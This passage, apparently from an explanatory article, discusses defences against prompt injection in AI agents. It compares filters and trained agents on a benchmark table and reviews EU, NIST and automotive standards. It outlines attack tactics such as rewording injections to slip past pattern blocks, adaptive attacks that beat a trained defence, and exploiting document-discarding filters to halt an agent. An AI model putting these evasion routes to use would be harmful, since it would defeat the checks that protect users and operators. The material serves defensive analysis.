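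Layered checks reduce $q$. OpenAI combines model refusals, separate classifiers, and later analysis to detect and disrupt attackers who misuse its models for cyberattacks. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But their mistakes often aren't independent, because text that misleads one language model may also mislead another that checks its work.

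Filters can also stop the agent from doing its job. He et al. compared their own trained agent with several defences that leave the model unchanged, using five fixed attacks on AgentDojo. The table shows the average results for Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
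| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (trained agent) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

PromptGuard does not appear to hurt the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. Under attack, however, the agent completes far fewer tasks with PromptGuard than with no defence, because the filter discards the whole document that contains the injection, including the parts the user needs. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working could exploit this, and validation on benign tasks would not reveal the problem.

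PIPETTE does best in all three columns, but these tests come from its own developers and use fixed attacks. In separate tests, adaptive attacks succeeded against its agents in up to 10% of the 40 difficult cases after about 250 attempts per case. The attacker was a small model with no instructions for defeating PIPETTE in particular.

Fast repair reduces $T$. This can matter more than the other factors once an attacker has found a working attack, because they can repeat it until someone stops them. Google controls some of its defences through a central set of rules, covering things like suspicious links and the order in which an agent may use its tools. Gavish explains that staff can change these rules, or block a particular pattern of text, faster than they can retrain a model. Attackers can easily evade a block on one pattern by rewording, so it mostly gains time for a more general repair.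 The block also depends on someone noticing the attack.

Of these safeguards, limits on permissions depend least on how clever the attacker is. An attacker can raise $q$ by rewording an injection and $n$ by opening more accounts, but neither tactic gives an agent access to an account it lacks permission to use. So for a system that can do serious harm, it makes sense to set these limits first and use red teaming to test whether they hold.

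### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats accidental failure and deliberate attack separately. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to cope with errors and faults, and also to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including with adversarial examples. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks continuously throughout the system's life. The Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or specify how strong the test attacks must be.

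Article 55 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce it from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

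In the United States, NIST's voluntary guide to adversarial machine learning, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks and defences and discusses the defences' limitations, but it isn't a test that a product can pass. In January 2026, NIST asked for advice on securing AI agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions established security practices, such as giving each system only the access it needs, alongside newer methods designed for agents. CAISI, which is part of NIST, argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers keep changing their methods.

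Car makers use separate standards for accidents and attacks. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera misreading a dirty sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. A stop sign with adversarial stickers is hard to place under any one of these standards, because someone has caused the error on purpose, but the car has no fault and nobody has broken into its computers. A manufacturer could test thoroughly for dirty signs under one standard and for hacking under another without trying the stickers.

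UN Regulation 155, which many countries apply when they approve new vehicle types, comes closer to requiring a continuous cycle. Manufacturers must have processes to monitor for cyberattacks, respond to them, and check whether their protections still work as new threats appear.
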